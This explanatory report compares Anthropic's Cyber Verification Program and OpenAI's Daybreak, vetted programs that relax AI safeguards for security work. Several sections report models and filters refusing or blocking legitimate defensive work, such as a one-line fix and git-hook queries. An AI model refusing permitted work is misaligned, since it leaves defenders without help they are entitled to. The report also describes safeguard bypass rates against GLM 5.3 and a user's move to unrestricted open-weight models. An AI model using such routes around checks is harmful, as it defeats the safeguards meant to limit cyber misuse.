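# Vetted access to AI cyber capabilities: Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak

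## How the two programs came about

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber loosen the companies' restrictions on cybersecurity work for people and organizations they have vetted. Members get help with tasks that the companies' public models decline, such as writing code that breaks into a test system. Both programs date from the first months of 2026. Trusted Access for Cyber is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's umbrella name for its cyber defense work, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now uses the name Daybreak Access for the vetted part.

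### Why the companies block security work

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things the owner never intended, and an exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. Much defensive work consists of attacking systems. In penetration testing, a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. In red teaming, the testers go further and imitate a real adversary. Because attackers and defenders need the same skills, people in the field call these capabilities dual use.

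OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example in which a user asks the model for a proof of concept, a small working exploit that demonstrates a flaw. The flaw is CVE-2025-55182, a critical vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. It lets an attacker run commands remotely on a vulnerable server, and React's developers described it publicly in December 2025. For an approved defender, GPT-5.5 wrote a deliberately vulnerable practice server, a script that attacks it, and a guide covering both the attack and the remedies.

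A defender can run that script against an unpatched copy of the company's own software. If the script breaks in, the flaw is real and the company is exposed. The defender then installs the update and runs the script again. If it fails, that is evidence that the update works. An attacker can run the same script against someone else's server by changing the address, and nothing in the script shows who owns the target.

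OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live web address, using a harmless command that prints the operating system's name and version. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the approved user, and offered a way to check for the flaw without exploiting it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, wrote the attack workflow and tested it on the practice server. Much milder requests are ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it.

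A request like this can fail in two ways. A classifier, which is an automated filter separate from the model, can read the input or output and stop the response. The model itself can also decline, as it has been trained to do, which is called a refusal. In the React example, an ordinary user might see a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, or a reply in which GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and suggested a version scanner instead.

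A company can relax a classifier for a single account, but refusals are built into the model and usually take further training to remove. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI gave this as its reason for building a separate model. It said that its general-purpose model, even without the outer filters, still refused requests such as penetration tests of production systems.

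Filters also catch harmless work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The tool returned an error message about violative cyber content. Filters tight enough to stop attackers will produce many such errors for the people a company most wants as customers for security work. Vetting can spare those people the errors without loosening the filters for everyone.

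### OpenAI's pilot and Project Glasswing

OpenAI acted first. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it began funding defenders through a grant program and evaluating its models' cyber capabilities in 2023. It added safeguards aimed specifically at cyber misuse in 2025. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, its scale for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) also quoted the company as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI called its new safeguards precautionary.

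Trusted Access for Cyber began the same day, as a pilot. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer obstacles on security tasks. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a second, invitation-only program, which OpenAI opened to a limited set of organizations. OpenAI did not give the size of either group. It warned that developers doing security work might run into the new filters while it was still calibrating them. It also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

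Anthropic started with a model it had decided not to release to the public. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), models could by then outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One of its examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely.

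Anthropic limited Glasswing to organizations it selected. It named eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Members were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which much commercial software depends on.

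### The original Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, but said it first needed filters that could stop their most dangerous outputs. It chose to test those filters on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out the week after Glasswing. Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities specifically, and released it with safeguards that automatically detect and block high-risk security requests. In the release announcement, it invited professionals who did vulnerability research, penetration testing or red teaming to apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) reported the arrangement on April 21.

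Glasswing and the CVP began within days of each other. Glasswing gave participants access to a model that the public could not use, while CVP members used the public models with some of the blocks removed.

The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as of July 2026, divides the blocked work into two categories. "Prohibited use" covers activities with little or no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, and these stayed blocked even for CVP members. "High risk dual use" covers work such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools, which the program existed to unblock.

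Applying was free and fairly simple. In April, customers filled out one form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Organizations with zero data retention, meaning the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs, were not eligible. By July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. Approval covered only the organization's account, not its users' personal accounts. Customers using Claude through Microsoft's cloud could apply, but those using Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI could not. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form.

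How many organizations joined is unknown. Anthropic published a figure for Glasswing, but its announcements and support pages for the original CVP contain none.

### OpenAI widens access and launches Daybreak

On April 14, a week after Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures described the program's intended size, not its membership at the time. The company also added tiers above the basic identity check for people willing to prove in more detail that they worked in cyber defense. Individuals verified their identity and enterprises requested access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

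The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to take on more advanced work, such as binary reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). OpenAI at first limited the model to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organizations that had signed up. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were among them, and all five were also launch partners in Glasswing, so large security firms and banks did not have to choose between the two programs. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

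On May 7 OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It now offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized jobs such as red teaming. GPT-5.5-Cyber was barely more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, and recommended that most defenders keep using GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access.

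OpenAI introduced the Daybreak name four days later, on May 11, 2026. Its post "Introducing Daybreak", which MobileSyrup reproduced, carries that date, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) covered the launch the same day. Some reports place the launch in June, but OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) of June 22 opens with the statement that the company is "expanding" Daybreak. That announcement brought the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, this time with more capability as well as fewer refusals, which probably explains why those reports treated it as the launch.

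The June announcement also expanded membership. In the preceding month, OpenAI had formed Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA. A new partner program let security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products. Customers would benefit from the model's work, but only the security companies could give it instructions.

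### Glasswing grows, and a government order interrupts it

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Glasswing by inviting about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, so the number active that month may have been lower.

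The first group of partners came largely from the technology industry. The second added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many of its members were vendors whose code other organizations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not publish the new names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had received access. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources who said the security companies Netskope and Rubrik were in the group.

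Even 200 was far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic said needed the most advanced cyber tools. The company said it would keep adding Glasswing members and scale up the CVP until it offered Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. That plan already pointed toward the October merger.

On June 9 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use that blocked dual-use cyber work. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, remained limited to approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on a strategy of selective access, and noted that this gave them a say in which defenders could use the strongest tools.

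The US government then issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Baran reported for Cyber Security News that access to Mythos 5 returned in phases, starting with defenders in critical sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance, while Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Fable 5.

### Two tiers at OpenAI, three at Anthropic

By August, the most common complaint about both companies' models was that they still refused legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber. On August 10, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and reorganized its program into two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which gives access to general-purpose models with relaxed safeguards,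 and Daybreak Red, which gives access to the models OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI said that both individuals and organizations could apply for either tier.

OpenAI released the first figure for actual use on September 3, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. One organization can have several workspaces, so the number of separate institutions may be lower. The total still suggests a program much broader than Glasswing, but OpenAI did not break it down by Blue and Red, and most members may have had only the more limited form of access. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water systems, electric grid operators, local governments and others with small security budgets.

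Anthropic set out its own plans on August 21 in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). CVP members would first get broader dual-use capabilities on the Opus and Sonnet models, then access to Mythos-class models. Other customers would get the results of Mythos 5 without being able to prompt it. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, began using Mythos 5 for its scans that day, and partner companies were to build the model into their own defensive tools, much as OpenAI's partners had been doing with GPT-5.5 since June.

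On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the CVP. Until then, the CVP had offered one level of access to Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7 and to Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The merged program kept the CVP name and has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Every tier includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher who qualifies for Defense Access can now use a family of models that in April was open only to organizations Anthropic chose. Only organizations can apply for the upper two tiers. According to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Specialized Access is for a small group authorized to test safety-critical systems, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

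Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access, the lowest tier, sufficient for most new applicants that operate critical infrastructure, and operating it does not by itself qualify them for a higher tier. A water utility that joined Glasswing in June would therefore move to Specialized Access, while a similar utility applying in October would normally start in Defense Access.

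## What the models block by default and what approval changes

Suppose an engineer, like the defender in the React example, asks an AI model for an exploit to test her own company's server. Anthropic and OpenAI normally block this request from an ordinary user. The effect of approval depends on whether a filter around the model or the model itself blocked the request.

### An ordinary user's request to Claude

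Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a support page with rules as of September 2026, they check the user's latest message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results, Claude's memory and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services. A file or search result could therefore trigger a block even if the engineer's own message were harmless.

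On Opus 5 and 5.5, the cyber classifiers look for offensive work such as generating exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Users can still ask Claude to search source code for vulnerabilities. A likely reason for the difference is that a company normally has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled program.

When a classifier flags the engineer's request, Claude by default runs it again on Opus 4.8, a less capable model. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until she switches back, but the classifiers may then flag it again because it still contains the original request. Opus 4.8 also has filters. If they also block the request, she can reword it or apply to the CVP.

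If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. For software that calls Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API), switching is off until the developer sets it up. Until then, a blocked request returns a success code and a field giving the reason the model stopped, so a program that checks only for error codes could miss the block.

Anthropic does not charge for a cyber request that it blocks before Claude has written anything. It does charge for such blocks in three other areas, including biology, explaining that its false positive rates are lowest there. This implies that the cyber classifiers block legitimate work more often than the classifiers in those areas do.

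Anthropic published a more detailed account of its cyber classifiers when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after the government's suspension. Anthropic sorted cyber work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, denial of service, evading antivirus software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
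| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The engineer's exploit falls in the high-risk dual-use category. The category for vulnerability finding depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic would want to block the search for a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, but once many available models can find the flaw, it considers it better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

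The blocks on low-risk and benign work come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier cannot perfectly separate dangerous requests from safe ones, so Anthropic sets it to block anything that does not look clearly safe. A wider margin blocks more attacks but also more harmless work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026) says the safeguards on the public models are conservative and "block most cyber work". Anthropic's support page of the same date says customers do not need the CVP to review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts. The two statements are compatible if "cyber work" means specialist security work. But a programmer can easily move from routine work to specialist work, for instance by fixing a bug and then asking for proof that an attacker could have used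 it.

### What the CVP relaxes

After approval, the classifiers still run but block less. Since October 6, the organization's tier has determined how much Anthropic relaxes them. If the engineer's organization has a tier that covers exploit development, the classifiers should let her request through and Opus 5.5 should answer it directly.

CVP approval changes only the cybersecurity restrictions. A CVP member who asks about dangerous biology is subject to the same filters as anyone else, and Anthropic's Usage Policy, its general rules for customers, still applies in full.

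Anthropic warns members to expect some classifier blocks and model refusals even on work that their tier allows. The refusals can persist because Anthropic uses safety training alongside its classifiers. Logan Kelly reported on the blog of the software company Waxell that Anthropic describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model under two levels of safeguards.

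### OpenAI's filters and the model's own refusals

As of November 2026, OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak distinguishes the model's own refusals from system-level safeguards, which can block, slow, or reroute a request.

An ordinary user may first notice a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, as of July 2026, describes an automated check that can run before the user gets a response. If the check finds the response safe, the response continues; otherwise the user may get no response. OpenAI advises these users to narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they do not need. This advice would not help the engineer much, because she needs the exploit.

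An earlier version of the page, from June, gave more detail about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. While the check ran, the user could retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use these checks. OpenAI said Codex would not silently switch models through this control. The user decided whether to accept a weaker model, whereas Claude switches by default and tells the user afterward. However, OpenAI's November guide mentions cases where the system routes a request to a fallback model and displays a message.

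OpenAI's checks also depend on an account's history. As of June, if an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky, OpenAI could check every request it sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI planned to apply these checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so activity in one could slow down the other. The extra checks were temporary, but new activity that looked risky could extend them. A security researcher could plausibly trigger them in a normal working day.

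Companies that use the API can face more serious consequences. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an undated guide for developers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The whole organization can lose access if it does not attach an identifier to each of its users. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate research.

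On August 10, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red also reduces those refusals, through specially trained models.

OpenAI's description had become more cautious by November. In its current overview, OpenAI states that most existing safeguards still apply under Blue and that neither tier removes all of them. It now describes the effect of approval on a general-purpose model as "reduced refusals". The term is a little confusing because, in the August announcement, OpenAI attributed Blue's effect to the removal of outer filters and treated the model's refusals as a separate problem.

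As of November, Blue members get the same safeguards as the public on Astra and on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red members can get fewer refusals on all three.

### How often OpenAI's models answer advanced requests

OpenAI has measured the difference with an internal test called Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test records how often a model responds to requests for advanced attack techniques. These include chaining several exploits together, bypassing a login and privilege escalation, which means gaining more control over a system than an account should have. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level and published these results on August 10:

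| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One sample prompt asks for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may get into an account without the password. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain a method. GPT-5.5-Cyber declined, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue.

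Removing the outer filters raised the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by only half a percentage point. For requests like these, the model's training therefore does nearly all the blocking, and a Blue member gains almost nothing. The table also shows why researchers complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI built it for them, but it failed to complete more than two in five of the requests.

The test is less informative about everyday defense because it consists of advanced offensive work, for which OpenAI recommends Red anyway. Blue might make a much larger difference to malware analysis or patch validation, where the filters may be the main obstacle, but the August post includes no completion rate for that kind of work.

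The test also counts responses without measuring their quality. ExploitBench, a separate test, requires a model to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue had the best result there under the standard limit of 300 turns, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals depend heavily on how someone presents a task, and that completing 2% of the requests in the first test does not mean the model avoids exploit development in general.

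OpenAI wrote the completion test, and its post does not give the number of prompts or the grading method. The figures also do not measure how well the models recognize malicious users. A 95% completion rate is good for defenders only if the people sending the requests are authorized to do the work, which OpenAI has to establish through vetting and monitoring.

### How members switch their access on

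Approval alone changes nothing for an OpenAI customer because the controls are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A company's workspace owner enables Daybreak for approved users and groups. For the API, an owner of the organization's API account enables it for particular projects, which cannot include the default project. A company that uses both the workspace and the API has to configure each separately.

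In the Codex app, the user then turns on a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default. In the command-line version, she types a short command. Developers using OpenAI's Responses API can choose Blue, Red or standard safeguards with a setting in each request. If they leave the setting out, older models use the highest Daybreak tier available to the project, but models from GPT-6.1 Terra onward use standard safeguards. Selecting Red does not change the model, so a developer who wants GPT-5.6-Cyber has to name it separately.

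Anthropic ties access to a group of users or an account. As of October 6, the procedure depends on the product:

- On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval. On a Team plan it applies to every user.
- On Enterprise plans, an owner assigns the program to a custom role and chooses which groups get it.
- In Claude Console, where companies manage their use of the API, an administrator assigns the program to a workspace other than the default one.
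- Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and turn on the tier there.

In Claude Console, the two upper tiers limit the number of users, and every administrator counts toward the limit. If an organization exceeds it, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it removes enough people. Anthropic advises organizations with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give access only to employees who need it.

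An OpenAI member can leave Daybreak off for ordinary programming and turn it on for a single task. At Anthropic, the relaxed safeguards cover all the work a person does in the approved workspace or role. On a small company's Team plan, they also cover employees who do no security work, such as an accountant. But Anthropic's method is harder to get wrong. An OpenAI member who forgets to turn Daybreak on gets the same blocks as the public and may think the approval has failed.

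### What stays forbidden after approval

As of October 6, Anthropic prohibits some activities in all three CVP tiers. Its list includes:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that its users cannot reach it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The October list of prohibited uses is shorter than the one Anthropic published for Fable 5, which also covered developing malware, evading security software and running servers that control infected machines. Red teams do some of these things routinely, and Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly use certain techniques on the Fable 5 list. The upper tiers may therefore allow some of this work. But Anthropic presents the October list as examples, so members cannot assume that anything missing from it is allowed.

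OpenAI's main rule is that members' work must be authorized. Members must accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using OpenAI's services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. OpenAI says this includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond what was authorized. The engineer may run her exploit against her company's server, but running it against a supplier's server without permission would break the rule, even if she meant to warn the supplier. Members also may not share their access with outsiders.

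The two approaches could lead to different answers when, for example, a company wants to flood its own website with traffic to see whether it stays up. OpenAI's wording appears to allow this if the company authorizes the test. Anthropic's list of prohibited activities contains no exception for a system's owner. However, *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a passage from the Usage Policy in force since November 12, under which the section on cyber misuse does not prohibit security testing on systems the user owns or operates. A company in this position would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

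### When the filters stop legitimate work

The request in the git hooks example from April had little to do with security. Two later accounts come from people doing security work, or something close to it, who drew opposite conclusions.

Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes being blocked on September 26 while using Claude Code with Opus 5.5. He is an administrator who also looks for vulnerabilities and reports them to the systems' owners. A message stated that the safeguards had flagged the session and that Opus 4.8 was answering instead. It also stated that the stronger safeguards on Opus 5.5 can flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

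He had not been planning anything offensive. He had run into similar blocks a few times while tracing a bug in FreeBSD, an operating system. He suspected that the cause might be something Claude had read during the session, since the classifiers check more than the user's messages. He applied to the CVP the same day and got access, but the program did not yet cover Opus 5.5, the model that had stopped him. Anthropic added it on October 6.

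Van de Meer nevertheless supports the restriction because so much security work is dual use. He wrote that he would have been more worried if Anthropic had no such barrier.

The second account, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 19, 2026), is much angrier. In it, techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project he was working on. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the work.

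He had run into the same obstacle before. Like the engineer in the example above, he needs to know whether an attacker could adapt published exploit code against him when a popular exploit affects software his service uses. Claude had directed him to an older model, which also resisted his requests. He objected to the CVP because he would have to show identification, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic aims to process applications to the lowest tier in two days.

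He eventually used EU-hosted open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which anyone can download and run. He said the model confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and verified the fix. He argued that criminals can use such models too, so the restrictions mostly hinder people who follow the rules.

His choice of model is awkward for Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They warned that this significantly increases the capabilities available to attackers, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

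It is hard to tell what went wrong from the post, which, as Cornelißen notes, describes one person's experience and does not name the Claude model involved. He attributes the problem to the technology, since the policy allows people to test their own systems but a filter cannot detect who owns a project. He suggests that users state clearly that the project is theirs and its purpose is defensive. This may help with an ambiguous request, but an attacker could type the same words.

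Anthropic does not dispute that its filters stop legitimate work. It says that it is adjusting the classifiers to reduce false positives and that it also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is. In October it said it was still working to reduce false positives for secure coding, the kind of work techtipsy describes.

Anthropic has given only one figure for this effort, and it is for Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Kelly reported that Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Interventions include both correct and mistaken blocks, so the figure does not show how far false positives fell. It also does not apply to Opus 5.5, the model that stopped van de Meer later that month.

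## The tiers and the work each one permits

Anthropic and OpenAI both require a higher access tier for security work that more closely resembles an attack. Anthropic has three tiers above its public models, and OpenAI has two.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Some security work needs no tier. In October 2026, Anthropic said anyone could use its public models for secure code review and threat modeling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system). It warned that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation.

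Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team. Suppose an alarm shows that an unknown program on an employee's laptop is sending files to an outside server. The company's response could involve every kind of work that Anthropic listed for this tier as of early December 2026:

- Watching for such alarms is part of security operations.
- Isolating the laptop and finding out how the program got there is incident response.
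- Taking the program apart to learn what it does is malware analysis.
- Writing a rule that will recognize the program next time is detection engineering.
- If the program got in through a software flaw, deciding how urgent the flaw is and confirming that it affects the company is vulnerability triage and validation.

Anthropic intends this tier for security teams and other employees who regularly do security work. Anthropic also includes critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers, and bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for payment.

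Red Team Access adds offensive work. Members can use Claude for authorized penetration testing and red teaming, for building exploits and other attack tools, and for adversary emulation, which means copying a particular attacker's methods to see whether the defenses would stop that attacker. The tier is for penetration testing firms and for in-house teams whose core work is offensive. A company that hires outsiders to test its systems would not normally need it, because Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply.

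Specialized Access covers penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, and research into what Anthropic calls "the highest-severity techniques". Anthropic does not define those techniques on its support page, so applicants cannot tell from the page alone which research requires this tier.

A company can hold more than one tier. Anthropic recommends giving Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and Red Team Access to penetration testers, red teamers and offensive researchers. It recommends Defense Access for the rest of the security team and for developers whose work touches on security.

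### OpenAI's standard, Blue and Red levels

OpenAI named its tiers after the two sides in a security exercise, the red team that attacks and the blue team that defends. People without approval, and members who have Daybreak switched off, get the standard level. As of November 30, 2026, OpenAI described this level as suitable for general defensive work and for developing secure software, including threat modeling, code review and patching.

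OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as a starting point for most security teams. Its listed uses are close to those of Defense Access and include malware analysis, incident response, detection engineering and vulnerability triage. OpenAI also lists secure code review and patch validation (checking that a patch fixes the vulnerability).

Daybreak Red covers offensive work, but OpenAI's description became vaguer during November. On November 21, OpenAI's help page listed penetration testing, red teaming, controlled vulnerability research, and exploit validation or development. By November 30, the table on that page listed only "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research".

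The shorter wording probably does not reflect a change in policy. A security assessment can include a penetration test, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* gives red teaming and penetration testing as examples of Red work. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) also described Red as a program for offensive red teaming. But a customer reading only the new table could no longer be sure that the tier covers exploit development.

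Three of the names are easy to confuse. Red Team Access is a tier in Anthropic's program, Daybreak Red is an OpenAI access tier, and Daybreak Red Team is a software feature in OpenAI's Daybreak plugin for Codex. The feature supports authorized security assessments. The plugin's other part, Daybreak Defense Factory, scans code continuously, investigates findings and prepares patches. OpenAI presents Blue and Red as the way to do security work outside the plugin.

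### The programs compared by task

This table gives the lowest level at which each company's published descriptions appear to permit a task. The first column reflects Anthropic's rules as of early December 2026. The second combines the two November versions of OpenAI's help page, because the earlier one is more specific about Red.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code review | No tier needed | Standard (unclear: also listed under Blue) |
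| Malware analysis | Defense Access (unclear: public models may allow some of it) | Blue (unclear: also listed as offensive work) |
| Vulnerability triage | Defense Access | Blue |
| Exploit validation | Defense Access (unclear: the tier lists "vulnerability" validation) | Red (unclear: overlaps with validation at lower levels) |
| Exploit development | Red Team Access | Red |
| Penetration testing | Red Team Access | Red |
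| Testing of power grids or interbank transfer systems | Specialized Access | Red (unclear: no separate rule published) |

The overlap on code review is probably harmless. A developer can ask any of OpenAI's public models to check code for mistakes, and Blue may help when the review leads to questions that the standard safeguards would block.

Malware analysis is harder to assign to a tier. In its account of the Fable 5 filters, Anthropic classed reverse engineering malware as benign work that the model should allow, but its October page warned of interruptions. An analyst might therefore manage without the CVP but could not count on doing so. On November 21, OpenAI listed malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorized offensive testing, possibly because defenders study malware to stop it and red teams study it to imitate it. Blue explicitly includes the task, so a defender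 should not need Red for it.

Anthropic's customers need no approval to triage security alerts. Defense Access covers triaging vulnerabilities, which may require discussing in detail how an attacker could use each one.

### Where defense ends and offense begins

The companies differ most on validation. Validating a vulnerability means confirming that a reported flaw is real, and validating an exploit means confirming that a particular attack works. Running an exploit is often the most convincing way to confirm a flaw, so a single test can count as both.

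Anthropic includes vulnerability validation in Defense Access but leaves exploit development to Red Team Access. It seems to draw the line between confirming a weakness and building the means to attack it. If the engineer from the earlier example wants Claude's help running a published exploit against her company's test server, Defense Access probably covers the work. If no exploit exists and Claude has to write one, her company would need Red Team Access.

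Anthropic places bug bounty hunters in Defense Access, but companies often want a demonstration before they pay for a reported flaw. The tier would be of limited use to these researchers if it blocked every small proof of concept, so Anthropic may allow simple demonstrations as part of validation. It has not published a rule for when a demonstration becomes exploit development.

OpenAI places the boundary earlier. When it introduced the two tiers in August, it assigned exploit validation to Red, and its help page still listed it there on November 21. Patch validation is in Blue. Under these labels, the defender in the React example seems to be doing exploit validation before the update and patch validation after it, even though the script and the server are the same.

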